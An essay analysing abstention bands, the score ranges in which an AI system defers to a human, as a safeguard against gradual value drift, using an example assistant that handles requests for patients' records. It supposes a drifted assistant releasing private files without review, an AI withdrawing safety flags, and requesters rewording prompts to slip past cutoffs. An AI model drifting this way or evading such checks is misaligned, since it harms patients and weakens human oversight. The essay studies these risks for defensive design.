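# Whether abstention bands merely relocate the cliff in AI decision thresholds

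## What an abstention band is and how drifting values cross it

Many automated systems turn a judgement into a score and compare it with a cutoff. For example, an AI assistant that handles requests for personal records might estimate the probability that releasing a record is right. It releases the record if the probability is above one half and refuses if it is below. An abstention band is a range of scores around the cutoff in which the system hands the decision to a human. Engineers have worked with bands since the 1950s, mostly to catch cases that a machine would probably get wrong. A band might also help when a system's values shift gradually after deployment and its behaviour flips with little notice.

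A small model makes the flip easy to see. Let d stand for how strongly the assistant's values favour release in a given case. The requester's need pushes d up, the privacy of the person in the record pushes it down, and at d = 0 the two balance. The assistant's score s, which is its own estimate from 0 to 1 that release is right, follows from d:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−βd))

Here β sets how steeply the score responds to d. Suppose β = 5 and an insurer asks for a patient's file without the patient's consent. The assistant starts with d = −0.30 for this request, which gives a score of 0.18, and it refuses. Its designers wanted this answer, which reflects the original values, meaning the values the system was meant to have.

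Suppose further training rewards the assistant for satisfying requesters, and its values drift so that it weighs their convenience a little more heavily against privacy. For the insurer's request, d rises to −0.20 and then to −0.10. The score rises to 0.27 and then to 0.38, and the assistant still refuses. Then d moves from −0.01 to +0.01, the score goes from 0.49 to 0.51, and the assistant releases the file. That last step was much smaller than the earlier ones, which did not change its behaviour. A cliff is a large change in behaviour, or in its harm, that comes from a very small change in the underlying values. The formula for s is smooth, so the cliff comes from the cutoff. A smaller β would not remove it, because any fixed rule that ends in either release or refusal has to jump somewhere.

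### Where the two edges come from

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine should abstain from a decision in a 1957 paper and returned to the problem in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's machines read printed characters, such as the numerals on bank cheques, some of which were ambiguous because the print was worn or smudged. The machine could either name a character or reject it, and rejected characters were rescanned or sent to a human inspector. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and asked which choice had the lowest expected loss.

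The same calculation works for the assistant. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a right decision has a loss of 0, and a deferral has a loss of 0.4, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. If s is the probability that release is right, the expected loss is 1 − s for releasing, s for refusing, and always 0.4 for deferring. At s = 0.45, refusing has an expected loss of 0.45 and releasing 0.55, so deferring is best. At s = 0.30, refusing has an expected loss of only 0.30, so the assistant should refuse. Deferring is best when both s and 1 − s exceed 0.4, so the edges of the band are 0.4 and 0.6.

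With a general deferral cost c, the band runs from c to 1 − c, so its width is 1 − 2c. At c = 0, every case would go to a human. At c = 0.1, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It narrows as c rises and vanishes at c = 0.5. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri explain in *Learning with Rejection* that a random guess between two answers never has an expected cost above one half, so deferring at that cost or higher is no better than guessing.

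For the insurer's request, the edges at 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to d = −0.08 and d = +0.08. As d rises, the two designs behave like this:

| d | Score s | One cutoff at 0.5 | Band from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.18 | refuse | refuse |
| −0.10 | 0.38 | refuse | refuse |
| −0.01 | 0.49 | refuse | defer |
| +0.01 | 0.51 | release | defer |
| +0.10 | 0.62 | release | release |
| +0.30 | 0.82 | release | release |

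*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of an edge a score lies. If deferral costs 0.2, scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Designers can therefore get by without exact probabilities, but drift is harder to spot because a score can move a long way between edges without changing anything the assistant does.

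The band need not sit evenly around 0.5. Chow's 1957 paper allows different mistakes to have different costs, and for personal records they surely do, since nobody can take back a file once it is out. Suppose a wrong release costs 4 and a wrong refusal still costs 1. Without a band the assistant should release only above 0.8. With deferral at 0.4, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.9, and it survives until deferral costs 0.8. (The examples below keep to equal costs, where the arithmetic is simpler.)

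A band also withholds some correct answers. Chow noted in 1970 that rejecting cases seldom reduces errors one for one, because the machine would have got some of those cases right. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the assistant's better guess is right at least half the time, so on average at least half of a reviewer's decisions in this range will confirm what the assistant would have answered.

In practice few organisations can say what a deferral costs them. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, avoid this problem by fixing the share of cases the system must decide by itself, then deferring the interval of scores that leaves the fewest errors among those cases. Their example is prostate cancer screening, where a common blood test produces many false alarms and also misses cancers. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction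 in Classification Systems*, start from a budget for human review. The best use of that budget is to review the cases with scores closest to 0.5, provided that the scores are accurate probabilities, the reviewers never err, and the aim is to get as many cases right as possible. Both methods produce a band around the ordinary cutoff, but its edges now depend on which cases arrive as well as on costs.

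Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing a case to a human. Learning to defer instead trains a system to choose between deciding and handing over according to how good the human is at that sort of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* with the example of a model that is poor at spotting one unusual form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert answers. When all mistakes count equally and deferring carries no penalty, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. If the human is also equally reliable on every case, this rule produces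 Chow's band, with edges at 0.4 and 0.6 for a reviewer who is right 60 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 and 0.9 for one who is right 90 per cent of the time. Most work on learning to defer assumes that the human's reliability is constant over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let it vary, as when a radiologist tires during a shift, but keep the task fixed. Value drift is nearly the reverse, because the machine's side of the comparison changes.

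### Three things that can drift

People use the word "drift" loosely, and a band responds quite differently depending on what has moved.

The score of a case can drift even when the case stays the same. The insurer's request scores 0.18 in one month and 0.62 some months later. Value drift changes the score by changing d. A change in β can also change the score, without changing which way the assistant leans. At d = 0.05 and β = 5, the score is 0.56 and the request goes to a human, but if β rises to 10, the score becomes 0.62 and the assistant releases the file by itself.

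Drift of this kind also makes the expected-loss calculation behind the band wrong, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. At a score of 0.62, the assistant calculates an expected loss of 0.38 for release, slightly less than the 0.40 for deferring. Judged by the original values, the chance that release is right is still 0.18, so the expected loss is 0.82. Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are true. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) observe that theoretical work often takes confidence scores as given, whereas in practice designers have to derive them from the model. Once the model's values have drifted, its scores measure agreement with the new values.

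The edges of the band can move even if no score changes, because someone may reset them or the cost that justified them may change. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model backed by a limited number of human experts, where the cost of a deferral depends on how busy the experts are. If a growing queue raises that cost from 0.40 to 0.45 and the edges follow, the band shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. A request with a score of 0.57, which went to a human last week, is now released automatically. Training that changes a system's values can also move the edges by changing when the system defers. This risk is greatest when the same model scores requests and decides which ones to defer.

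The mix of cases can also drift. In Muric and Minton's system for matching records that refer to the same thing, most scores lie close to 0 or 1. Their simulations draw 10,000 cases at a time from distributions with that shape, and only about 33 of them would fall in a band from 0.4 to 0.6. If 100 of the clear-cut cases were replaced by borderline ones, the deferral rate (the share of cases that go to a human) would roughly quadruple, even though the band's edges and the scores of the remaining cases hadn't changed. So a jump in the deferral rate doesn't reliably show that values have changed.

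A changing mix can also bring requests unlike anything in the system's training data. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, where a model abstains because the answer is unclear, from novelty rejection, where it abstains because the case is unfamiliar. A band on the score handles ambiguity but can miss novelty, because many standard models learn only the boundary between two answers and cannot detect that a case lies far from their training data. An assistant built that way could give a strange new kind of request a score of 0.95 and release the record without a human seeing it.

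### The objection

The objection to using an abstention band against value drift is that it replaces one edge with two, and a drifting score crosses each as abruptly as it crossed the single cutoff. On this view, the band only moves the cliff for automatic release of the insurer's request from 0.5 to 0.6.

The table shows why this has some force, and also what it leaves out. With one cutoff, the assistant goes straight from refusing the insurer to releasing the file, whereas the band sends the request to a human from d = −0.08 to d = +0.08. That human sees a request the assistant used to refuse unaided. The jump into the band may do much less harm than the jump out of it, and the score may stay there long enough for someone to ask why these requests have started to arrive.

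Whether anyone gets that chance depends on whether the band's edges stay fixed as the model's values drift, how fast the values drift, and how reviewers respond. The score might climb through the band over months, or a single update might carry it straight from 0.38 to 0.62. Reviewers might notice the change and get someone to correct the system, or they might just clear the queue. No known study has put a band on a deployed model and then let the model's values drift, so the evidence has to come from related research on deferral, calibration (how well scores match real frequencies), drift detection and human review.

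## The case that a band only moves the edge

A rule that chooses between release and refusal must jump at least once as d changes. Adding deferral as a third action raises the minimum to two jumps.

### Why n actions need at least n − 1 jumps

A jump here is a value of d for which every neighbourhood, however small, contains values that lead to different actions. Suppose the rule uses n actions, each covering an interval of d of nonzero width. The proof has four steps.

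1. For each action, pick a value of d inside a stretch where the rule takes that action. List these n values from lowest to highest.
2. Take two neighbours on the list. For the assistant with a band from 0.4 to 0.6, these might be d = −0.30, where it refuses, and d = 0, where it defers. Check the midpoint, d = −0.15. The action there can't match both ends, because the ends differ from each other, so at least one half of the interval still has different actions at its two ends. Keep that half. (The assistant refuses at −0.15, so keep −0.15 to 0.)
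3. Halve again, and go on halving. The intervals shrink towards a single value of d, and each has different actions at its two ends, so that value is a jump. In the example it is −0.08, the lower edge of the band.
4. The jump can't fall on a value from the original list, because the action is constant around each of those. It must lie strictly between two neighbours. A list of n values has n − 1 gaps, and each gap contains a jump of its own.

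The stretches need some width because otherwise two jumps could occur at the same point. An assistant that deferred only at exactly d = 0 would switch from refusing to releasing there, but it would hardly ever defer.

A real system's values probably involve many quantities that drift at once. Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, proves a lemma that covers this case for two actions. The input can be any connected space, roughly one that is all in one piece. If the system refuses for some settings of its values and releases for others, then however small a distance one picks, some two settings within that distance lead to different actions.

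Rounding doesn't avoid the problem either. A computer stores a score with a limited number of digits, so the score moves in tiny steps. If all the possible scores are listed in order, a rule that uses three actions still has to switch between them at least twice.

Adding more actions creates more jumps. If the assistant could also release a file with the names removed and send hard cases to a privacy officer instead of a clerk, it would have five actions and at least four jumps. To avoid jumps, it would have to vary the amount released or the probability of release smoothly instead of choosing among separate actions.

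### Lamport's railway crossing

In *Buridan's Principle* (2012), drafted in 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport makes a related argument about how long decisions take. He starts from the old puzzle of a donkey that starves exactly halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. His principle is that no physical device can be guaranteed to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuous quantity.

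Lamport's main example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross ahead of the train or wait for it. A driver who gets there an hour early will be on the far side when the train comes, and one who gets there just after the train will be on the near side. Cars and drivers are physical things, so Lamport assumes that the car's position when the train arrives depends continuously on when the car reached the crossing. As that time gets later, the position has to pass through every point between the far side and the near side, including the track. For some range of arrival times, then, the driver starts across, brakes, and starts again, and the train hits the car.

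Lamport argues that a rule to stop when unable to decide "merely pushes the decision back one level", since the driver must now decide whether the case is too close to decide. Most people who hear the problem propose this rule, but some drivers will be unsure whether it applies, and they can run out of time too. Adding randomness does not help, because a random nudge is as likely to leave a driver undecided as to settle the matter. A crossing gate makes the accident rarer but does not rule it out, because a car that hesitates under a falling gate can end up on the track.

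Branicky proves something similar for an arbiter, a device that decides which of two people pressed a button first. No arbiter made of ordinary physical parts can always answer within a fixed time, even if it may give a third answer meaning "I don't know". This third answer is about the closest thing to abstention in the circuit literature.

A circuit is metastable when a storage element hovers between 0 and 1, or flips late. Bund, Lenzen and Medina (2026), in *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition*, note that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) credits the result to Marino and gives a bit-by-bit version of the argument that circuits can't reliably avoid it. If two inputs produce different outputs, and one input is changed into the other a bit at a time, with each bit passing through the in-between state,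 the output can also end up in between at some point. A metastability detector is itself a circuit that has to output yes or no, so it has the same weakness.

The same problem turns up in election law. In *An alternative to recounts in close elections*, Brad Templeton (2008) wanted a game of chance to settle very close races, because a lead smaller than the counting error is weak evidence of who won. But he saw that if dice decided every race within 1 per cent, "we have just moved the margin where people will fight". A candidate who trailed by 1.01 per cent would pay lawyers to find the few extra votes needed to get a dice throw. The following month, Charles Seife proposed in the *New York Times* that close elections be settled by a coin toss. In a note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls writing to the newspaper and to Seife about the flaw and getting no reply.

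Templeton's one concession, in reply to a reader, was that the fight at the new margin might be only half as big, because candidates there are contesting the difference between a certain result and an even chance.

### The parallel with vague words

Philosophers have made much the same complaint about words. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins, so the question of where day ends becomes the question of where twilight starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* applies the point to attempts to put a buffer zone between true and false: "Any finite number of intermediates just delays the inevitable." Sainsbury (1990), in *Concepts Without Boundaries*, uses the example of a child growing up. It is absurd to suppose that a single heartbeat ends childhood, and just as absurd to suppose that a single heartbeat turns a definite child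 into a borderline one. Putting a further borderline category around each border would turn one border into two, then four, then eight, and Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, disputes that the borders multiply like this, arguing that a borderline case usually isn't a third kind of thing. Someone who hesitates over whether a patch is red or orange has failed to settle on either colour, and hasn't found a third colour whose own limits are open to dispute. Wright also observes that adding a category changes what goes into the neighbouring ones. A child sorting bricks into red and blue will put many purplish ones in those two bins, and will move some of them when someone adds a purple bin.

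For abstention bands, I think (to put it no more strongly) the useful example is a word that Sainsbury made up.

"Child*" is true of people whose hearts have beaten fewer than a million times, false of those past a million and fifty, and borderline for everyone else. The word has borderline cases, but nobody could dispute where they begin. The edges of a band from 0.4 to 0.6 are just as exact. People can argue about whether 0.4 is a sensible place for the edge, but not about whether 0.41 lies inside the band. Sainsbury doesn't object to lines that people draw for practical reasons, as when a paint shop puts one of two nearly identical tubes on the red shelf and the other on the yellow shelf. Chow's edges are practical too, since they are based on the costs of mistakes and deferrals. The argument from vagueness works against anyone who thinks that the edge of a band marks a real difference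 between cases, but designers of bands don't have to think that.

### How much applies to software

Lamport's theorem concerns the time that a continuous physical device needs to decide, and for most purposes a computer isn't one. Lamport notes that computers normally read stored bits whose voltages lie in one of two separate ranges, and don't read a bit while it is changing. Delay becomes a problem only when a computer communicates with a device that doesn't share its clock, or converts an analogue signal into digits. Comparing a stored score of 0.3999 with an edge at 0.4 takes no longer than comparing a score of 0.1 with it, so a score near the edge of the band won't delay the assistant's decision.

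The theorem and the jump count are nevertheless related, because no process can be continuous, choose between separate actions and always finish on time. Lamport's driver is continuous and so sometimes runs out of time, while the assistant always finishes on time and so has to jump from one action to another.

The reply about levels does carry over, because it doesn't depend on time. With a band, the assistant no longer has to determine whether a request scores above 0.5, but it has to determine whether the request scores above 0.4. It refuses a request at 0.399 and sends one at 0.401 to a human. If the designers try to fix this by adding a small band from 0.38 to 0.42, in which a larger model decides whether to involve the human, the assistant will refuse a request at 0.379 and send one at 0.381 to the larger model.

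Moving the decision back a level can still help, though a result from machine learning suggests the benefit may be small. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, studies inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Tramèr proves that detecting and rejecting such inputs is only a little easier than classifying them correctly, if computing time is ignored. Many researchers had hoped for a larger difference.

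Suppose a detector gets every unaltered input right, and for alterations up to some size ε it either rejects the input or still gets it right. Tramèr turns this into a classifier that never rejects anything and is right for alterations up to ε/2. Whenever the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within a distance of ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's answer for that input. The unaltered original is in range, so the search always finds an accepted input. Everything in range is within ε of the original, so any answer the detector gives there is correct. The search may take impractically long, however. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε.

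So the option to reject can double the shift needed to cause a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant should refuse a request at d = −0.30 and release one at d = +0.30. With a single cutoff at 0, a shift of just over 0.30 in the wrong direction makes it answer one of them wrongly. With a band from −0.08 to +0.08, that takes a shift of just over 0.38. The widest band that still answers both requests before any drift runs almost from −0.30 to +0.30, and then it takes nearly 0.60. Tramèr's attacker changes the inputs while the model stays fixed, whereas value drift changes the model while the inputs stay fixed, but the arithmetic on d is the same.

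### The driver and the tree

Lamport gives another driving example, which supports using a band. A driver is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and must pass it on the left or the right. At a constant speed, some starting positions end in a crash, just as at the crossing. If the driver instead slows down according to how close the car's course will take it to the tree, the car always stops before hitting it. The driver may then sit there for a long time deciding which way to go. Lamport adds that the chance of waiting forever is much lower than the chance of crashing without stopping.

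It matters that the extra option is a stop. Lamport also considers an aircraft flying towards a balloon. The pilot can pass above it, below it or at any angle in between, and so has far more choice than the driver. But the aircraft can't stop, so it still hits the balloon from some starting positions.

A driver who hesitates at a railway crossing can end up stopped on the track, while one who hesitates over how to avoid a tree can park. An abstention band helps to the extent that deferring is similarly safe. If a patient's file stays locked until a human decides on an insurer's request for it, deferral itself risks only a delay. If the system releases the file automatically after 48 hours without a decision, the insurer can get the file without anyone having approved the request.

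The comparison with a driver is imperfect because the driver slows down gradually and a band has sharp edges. That difference is serious for a car, which keeps moving while the driver decides whether to brake. Software switches at once, so it doesn't run this risk.

Computer designers also found that they could tolerate the impossibility. Lamport guesses that some early systems failed once or twice a week because a circuit hadn't decided in time. Designers dealt with this by giving the circuit a little longer, since the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time. Branicky's calculation shows that the time needed grows only logarithmically as the gap between two inputs shrinks. Going from button presses a second apart to presses a millisecond apart adds about as much time as going from a millisecond to a microsecond.

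The damage from an undecided bit also depends on design. Bund and colleagues give the example of adding 37 to a number that could be 26 or 27 because its last bit is unstable. The answer should be 63 or 64, but in eight-bit binary these are 00111111 and 01000000, which differ in seven places, so an ordinary adder can produce anything from 0 to 127. With a code in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one place, and a circuit built for it, adding 37 to a number that could be 25 or 26 still gives an uncertain result, but it can only be 62 or 63.

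The counting argument has the same limitation as these impossibility results. It sets a minimum number of jumps but doesn't limit their size or the time between them. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 and a band from 0.499 to 0.501 both have two jumps, but measured in d the first is about a hundred times as wide, so a request that drifts at a steady pace spends about a hundred times as long inside it. The size of each jump depends on what happens to the deferred requests. If reviewers turn the insurer away every time, the jump at the lower edge does almost no harm. If they approve whatever reaches them, the file goes out at a score of 0.4, earlier than it would with no band.

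## The case that two smaller jumps are better than one

A band adds a jump, but each of its two jumps can be smaller than the single one it replaces.

By the system's own estimate, there is no cliff, because the options on either side of a cutoff have the same expected loss. At a score of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 whether the assistant refuses or releases. With a band, the expected loss is 0.40 at each edge, whether the assistant refuses or defers at 0.4, and whether it defers or releases at 0.6. Doctors set cutoffs at similar points of indifference. Without a test, there is one probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile. A test splits this cutoff in two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. At the lower cutoff, the doctor is indifferent between ruling out the disease and testing, and at the upper one, between testing and treating.

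The cliff appears when we judge the loss by the original values. Suppose a patient's former partner asks for the patient's new address, and by the original values releasing it is wrong with probability 0.95. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.05, deferring 0.40 and releasing 0.95, whatever score the assistant now gives the request.

| Edge | Change in action | Expected loss | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
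| Single cutoff | refuse to release | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Lower edge of band | refuse to defer | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Upper edge of band | defer to release | 0.40 to 0.95 | 0.55 |

An abstention band replaces one jump of 0.90 with two smaller ones, of 0.35 and 0.55. The total is unchanged, as critics say, but the band does more than move the cliff, because neither jump is as large as the original.

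If release is wrong with probability q and deferral carries a loss of c, the two jumps are c − (1 − q) and q − c, so lowering c shrinks the first and enlarges the second. With q = 0.95 and c = 0.1, they are 0.05 and 0.85, which makes leaving the band almost as bad as the original cliff. But the band then runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and d has to reach +0.44 before the assistant releases the address, compared with +0.08 when c = 0.4. The jumps are equal only at c = 0.5, where the band has no width. A wide band therefore makes the first jump small and moves the second further away, but does little to reduce the size of the second.

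The two jumps also differ in kind. Much of the 0.40 is staff time and delay, which end once the hospital fixes the assistant, but the hospital can't take back an address that has been given out.

The assistant also stops asking for review when review would help most. Muric and Minton calculate that a perfect reviewer prevents an expected loss equal to the smaller of s and 1 − s. Above 0.6, the assistant therefore expects a review to prevent less loss than it adds, but under the original values, a review of the address request would prevent an expected loss of 0.95.

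### When deferral does the damage

These figures assume that deferring produces a loss of 0.40. Suppose the loss for this request is instead 1.2, because the assistant tells the former partner that the request is under review, which confirms that the patient attends this hospital. The loss then jumps by 1.15 at the lower edge, from 0.05 to 1.2, which is worse than the original cliff. It falls by 0.25 at the upper edge, so the net change is still 0.90.

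Chow's rule would not produce a band at so high a cost, but designers may count the reviewer's time and forget the harm. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, which derives cutoffs for medical testing, adds a test's price to the harm it does the patient and uses the sum, here called t, in both cutoffs. Suppose the test is right 90 per cent of the time for sick and healthy patients alike, and each kind of treatment mistake counts as a loss of 1. The edges are then 0.1 + t and 0.9 − t. At t = 0.3 they are 0.4 and 0.6, the same as the assistant's band, and another 0.1 of harm makes them meet.

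Deferral caused harm during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo has since started giving its cars more information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively, which in effect narrows the abstention band.

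A robotaxi waiting in a traffic lane is more like Lamport's driver stopped on the railway track than the one parked in front of a tree, because the wait itself can be dangerous. The harm from each deferral also depended on how many other cars were asking for help. An estimate of that harm, such as 0.40, may be accurate on a normal day but far too low when value drift pushes a whole class of requests into the band at once.

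Deferral can also do harm by interrupting a task. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline to operate if in doubt rather than stop partway through, because an unfinished task can do more harm than one completed or never started. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that deferral recovers most before an agent commits itself, and may recover less as side effects build up. An assistant moving a clinic's records to a new system can safely defer before the first file, but halting halfway may leave doctors with two incomplete sets. It would be safer to score the whole task before starting than to score each file along the way.

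Even harmless deferral can cost more than it saves. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, compares a system that includes human review with full automation. When the cost of a missed case was set at 5, the system with review had a cost of 0.275, against 0.268 for full automation. Review lowered the cost by 19.2 per cent relative to automation when a miss was set at 10, and by 78.4 per cent when it was set at 100.

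### Ladders of responses

Designers can try to shrink the jumps further by adding responses between refusing and releasing everything.

OpenAI did something like this after finding a cliff in its own models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a compound used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second, which sounded only slightly more suspicious. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to also use a middle response, which gives general guidance without operational detail, and penalized unsafe answers according to their severity.

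GPT-5's remaining failures were milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but Yuan and colleagues also found milder failures when they compared two models that differed only in that training.

Adding a response also moves the edges of the band, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the assistant can release a summary of a record, with a loss of 0.2 if full release was right and 0.6 if it was wrong. To minimise its own expected loss, it should now refuse at scores below 0.4, defer from 0.4 to 0.5, release the summary from 0.5 to 0.67, and release the whole record above 0.67. For a request where release is wrong with probability 0.95, the summary has an expected loss of 0.58. The jumps in expected loss are then 0.35, 0.18 and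 0.37, so the largest falls from 0.55 to 0.37. But the assistant now discloses something without review at a score of 0.5, while the plain band would have deferred to a human up to 0.6.

The middle steps of a ladder often involve no human. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a safety check flags certain cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The company at first hid such safeguards in its Fable 5 model for requests about developing frontier language models, but agreed to make them visible after criticism (Fortune, 2026). Users who can't see that a model's behaviour has changed have little reason to ask why.

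*SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) describes a four-stage safety check for AI companions in which every stage except the third can keep or raise the level of intervention, but not lower it. In the third stage, an AI may withdraw a flag if it explains its reasoning. If that AI's values had drifted towards keeping users in conversation, it could withdraw flags that it should have kept.

### Deferring at random

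Random deferral can remove the jumps in expected loss. Suppose the chance of deferral rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.3 to 1 at 0.4, stays there until 0.6, and falls steadily back to 0 at 0.7. As the address request's score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, its expected loss by the original values rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.40. Between 0.6 and 0.7, it rises from 0.40 to 0.95.

Research funders face a version of the problem that Templeton saw in close elections. Many fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest with equal odds. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) point out in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that a proposal's chances jump at both edges of the lottery. In their example of eight proposals competing for two awards, one extra point from a reviewer lifts a proposal from no chance to one in three. In real data from two machine learning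 conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, one point on one review could change the chance of selection by more than 0.3. To reduce these jumps, they propose letting the chance rise in a straight line between the edges. A gentler slope makes the result less sensitive to a single review, but weaker proposals win more often.

Any one patient still gets one of two sharply different outcomes. At a score of 0.65, the assistant sends half of requests to a human and releases the address in the other half. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), which studies how to share out goods that arrive one at a time, proves that randomising can't improve a guarantee that must hold for every outcome of the coin tosses. If every possible run of tosses meets the guarantee, a fixed rule that copies one of those runs meets it too. The same reasoning applies to a promise never to release an address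 wrongly without review.

Requesters can also try again. If a request scores 0.65, someone who sends it three times has a seven in eight chance of getting the address without review at least once, unless the assistant reuses the first draw.

### Different cutoffs for entering and leaving

Small differences in wording might make the score for one kind of request vary between 0.39 and 0.41. If the band started at 0.4, the assistant would keep switching between refusing and deferring. Hysteresis prevents this by using different cutoffs for entering and leaving the band. If these requests enter the band at 0.42 and return to automatic refusal only below 0.38, variation between 0.39 and 0.41 doesn't change how the assistant handles them.

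Such flicker can make a system unusable. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes a controller that switched control between a human operator and a robot's own software when an error measure passed a single threshold. In a pilot, it switched so often that the researchers judged it impractical and designed another. *Eureka* (2026) uses separate upper and lower cutoffs to stop an AI research system from flipping between two ways of working when its estimates are noisy. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a gap between the two cutoffs guarantees a minimum time between switches. For example, if a score moves by at most 0.01 a day, a gap of 0.04 keeps switches at least four days apart.

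Hysteresis does not prevent the jumps caused by value drift, because drift can continue in one direction. A steadily rising score enters the band at 0.42 instead of 0.40, so the jump comes slightly later and is just as large. Hysteresis can even prolong the harm at the upper edge. Suppose the assistant starts releasing records at 0.65 and goes back to deferring only below 0.55. If its developers partly correct the drift and the score falls to 0.58, the assistant keeps releasing records that it would have sent to a human at 0.58 while the score was rising.

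A latch that works only in the cautious direction avoids this. After Anthropic's safeguards move a conversation to a less capable model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. Similarly, once a kind of request had entered the band, the hospital's assistant could keep deferring requests of that kind until a human allowed automatic decisions again. Gradual drift alone could then never lead to automatic release. However, the assistant would have to recognise which requests were of the same kind, and every brief move into the band would add to the reviewers' work until someone reset the latch.

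### Measuring the jump at a real edge

The losses in these examples are invented, but analysts can estimate the jump at a real edge with regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and below a cutoff. Requests that score 0.399 and 0.401 should be alike on average, except that a human decides the second group. If the share of correct decisions changes suddenly at 0.4, deferral is the likely cause.

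Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, apply this method to systems that hand cases to a human when a score passes a threshold. If analysts can see what the model would have answered on those cases, they can compare its answers with the human's directly. Without the model's answers, as in an outside audit where the owner won't share them, analysts can estimate the effect of deferring only at the cutoff. They must also assume that the model's accuracy and the human's would each change smoothly there.

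The experiments covered seven systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. When the model handled 20 per cent of the synthetic cases, deferring the cases at the cutoff lowered accuracy by 0.356. When it handled 60 per cent, deferring them raised accuracy by 0.485. Between these two cutoffs, where the system as a whole was most accurate, there was no significant jump. Most jumps in the real data were not statistically significant, perhaps because the test sets were small or because the human and the model were about equally accurate near the cutoff.

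The same method could detect value drift at the edge of a band. Suppose reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time, and a review must raise accuracy by 0.30 to be worth the time and delay. At a score of 0.6 the assistant should be right 60 per cent of the time, so a review should raise accuracy by just enough. For the address request the assistant is right only 5 per cent of the time, so a review raises accuracy by 0.85. The extra 0.55 is the jump at the upper edge in the first table.

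However, the estimate averages over every request near the edge. If one in ten of those requests has drifted this far, the gain from review rises only from 0.30 to 0.355, a change that takes many cases to detect. Separate estimates for different groups may help. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral significantly improved accuracy for male patients but not for female patients. Someone also has to judge the answers by the original values, because labels from the drifted model would hide the problem.

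The comparison can mislead if reviewers take more care over cases they know the system deferred, or if requesters learn where the cutoff is and reword their requests to get past it. Palomba and colleagues recommend checking whether cases pile up on one side of the cutoff. Analysts can also look for differences between the two sides in traits that deferral couldn't have affected, and for jumps at made-up cutoffs where nothing should change.

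Later work covers more complicated deployments. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a "fuzzy" version for scores that inform a human's decision without determining it. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) considers hospital alerts sent when a patient's warning score crosses a threshold. Staff measure the score repeatedly, and treatment after an alert can change later scores, so the result depends on which score the analyst uses. The assistant's data would have the same problem if people rewrote their requests after a deferral, because only the first attempt's score is certain to be unaffected by deferral.

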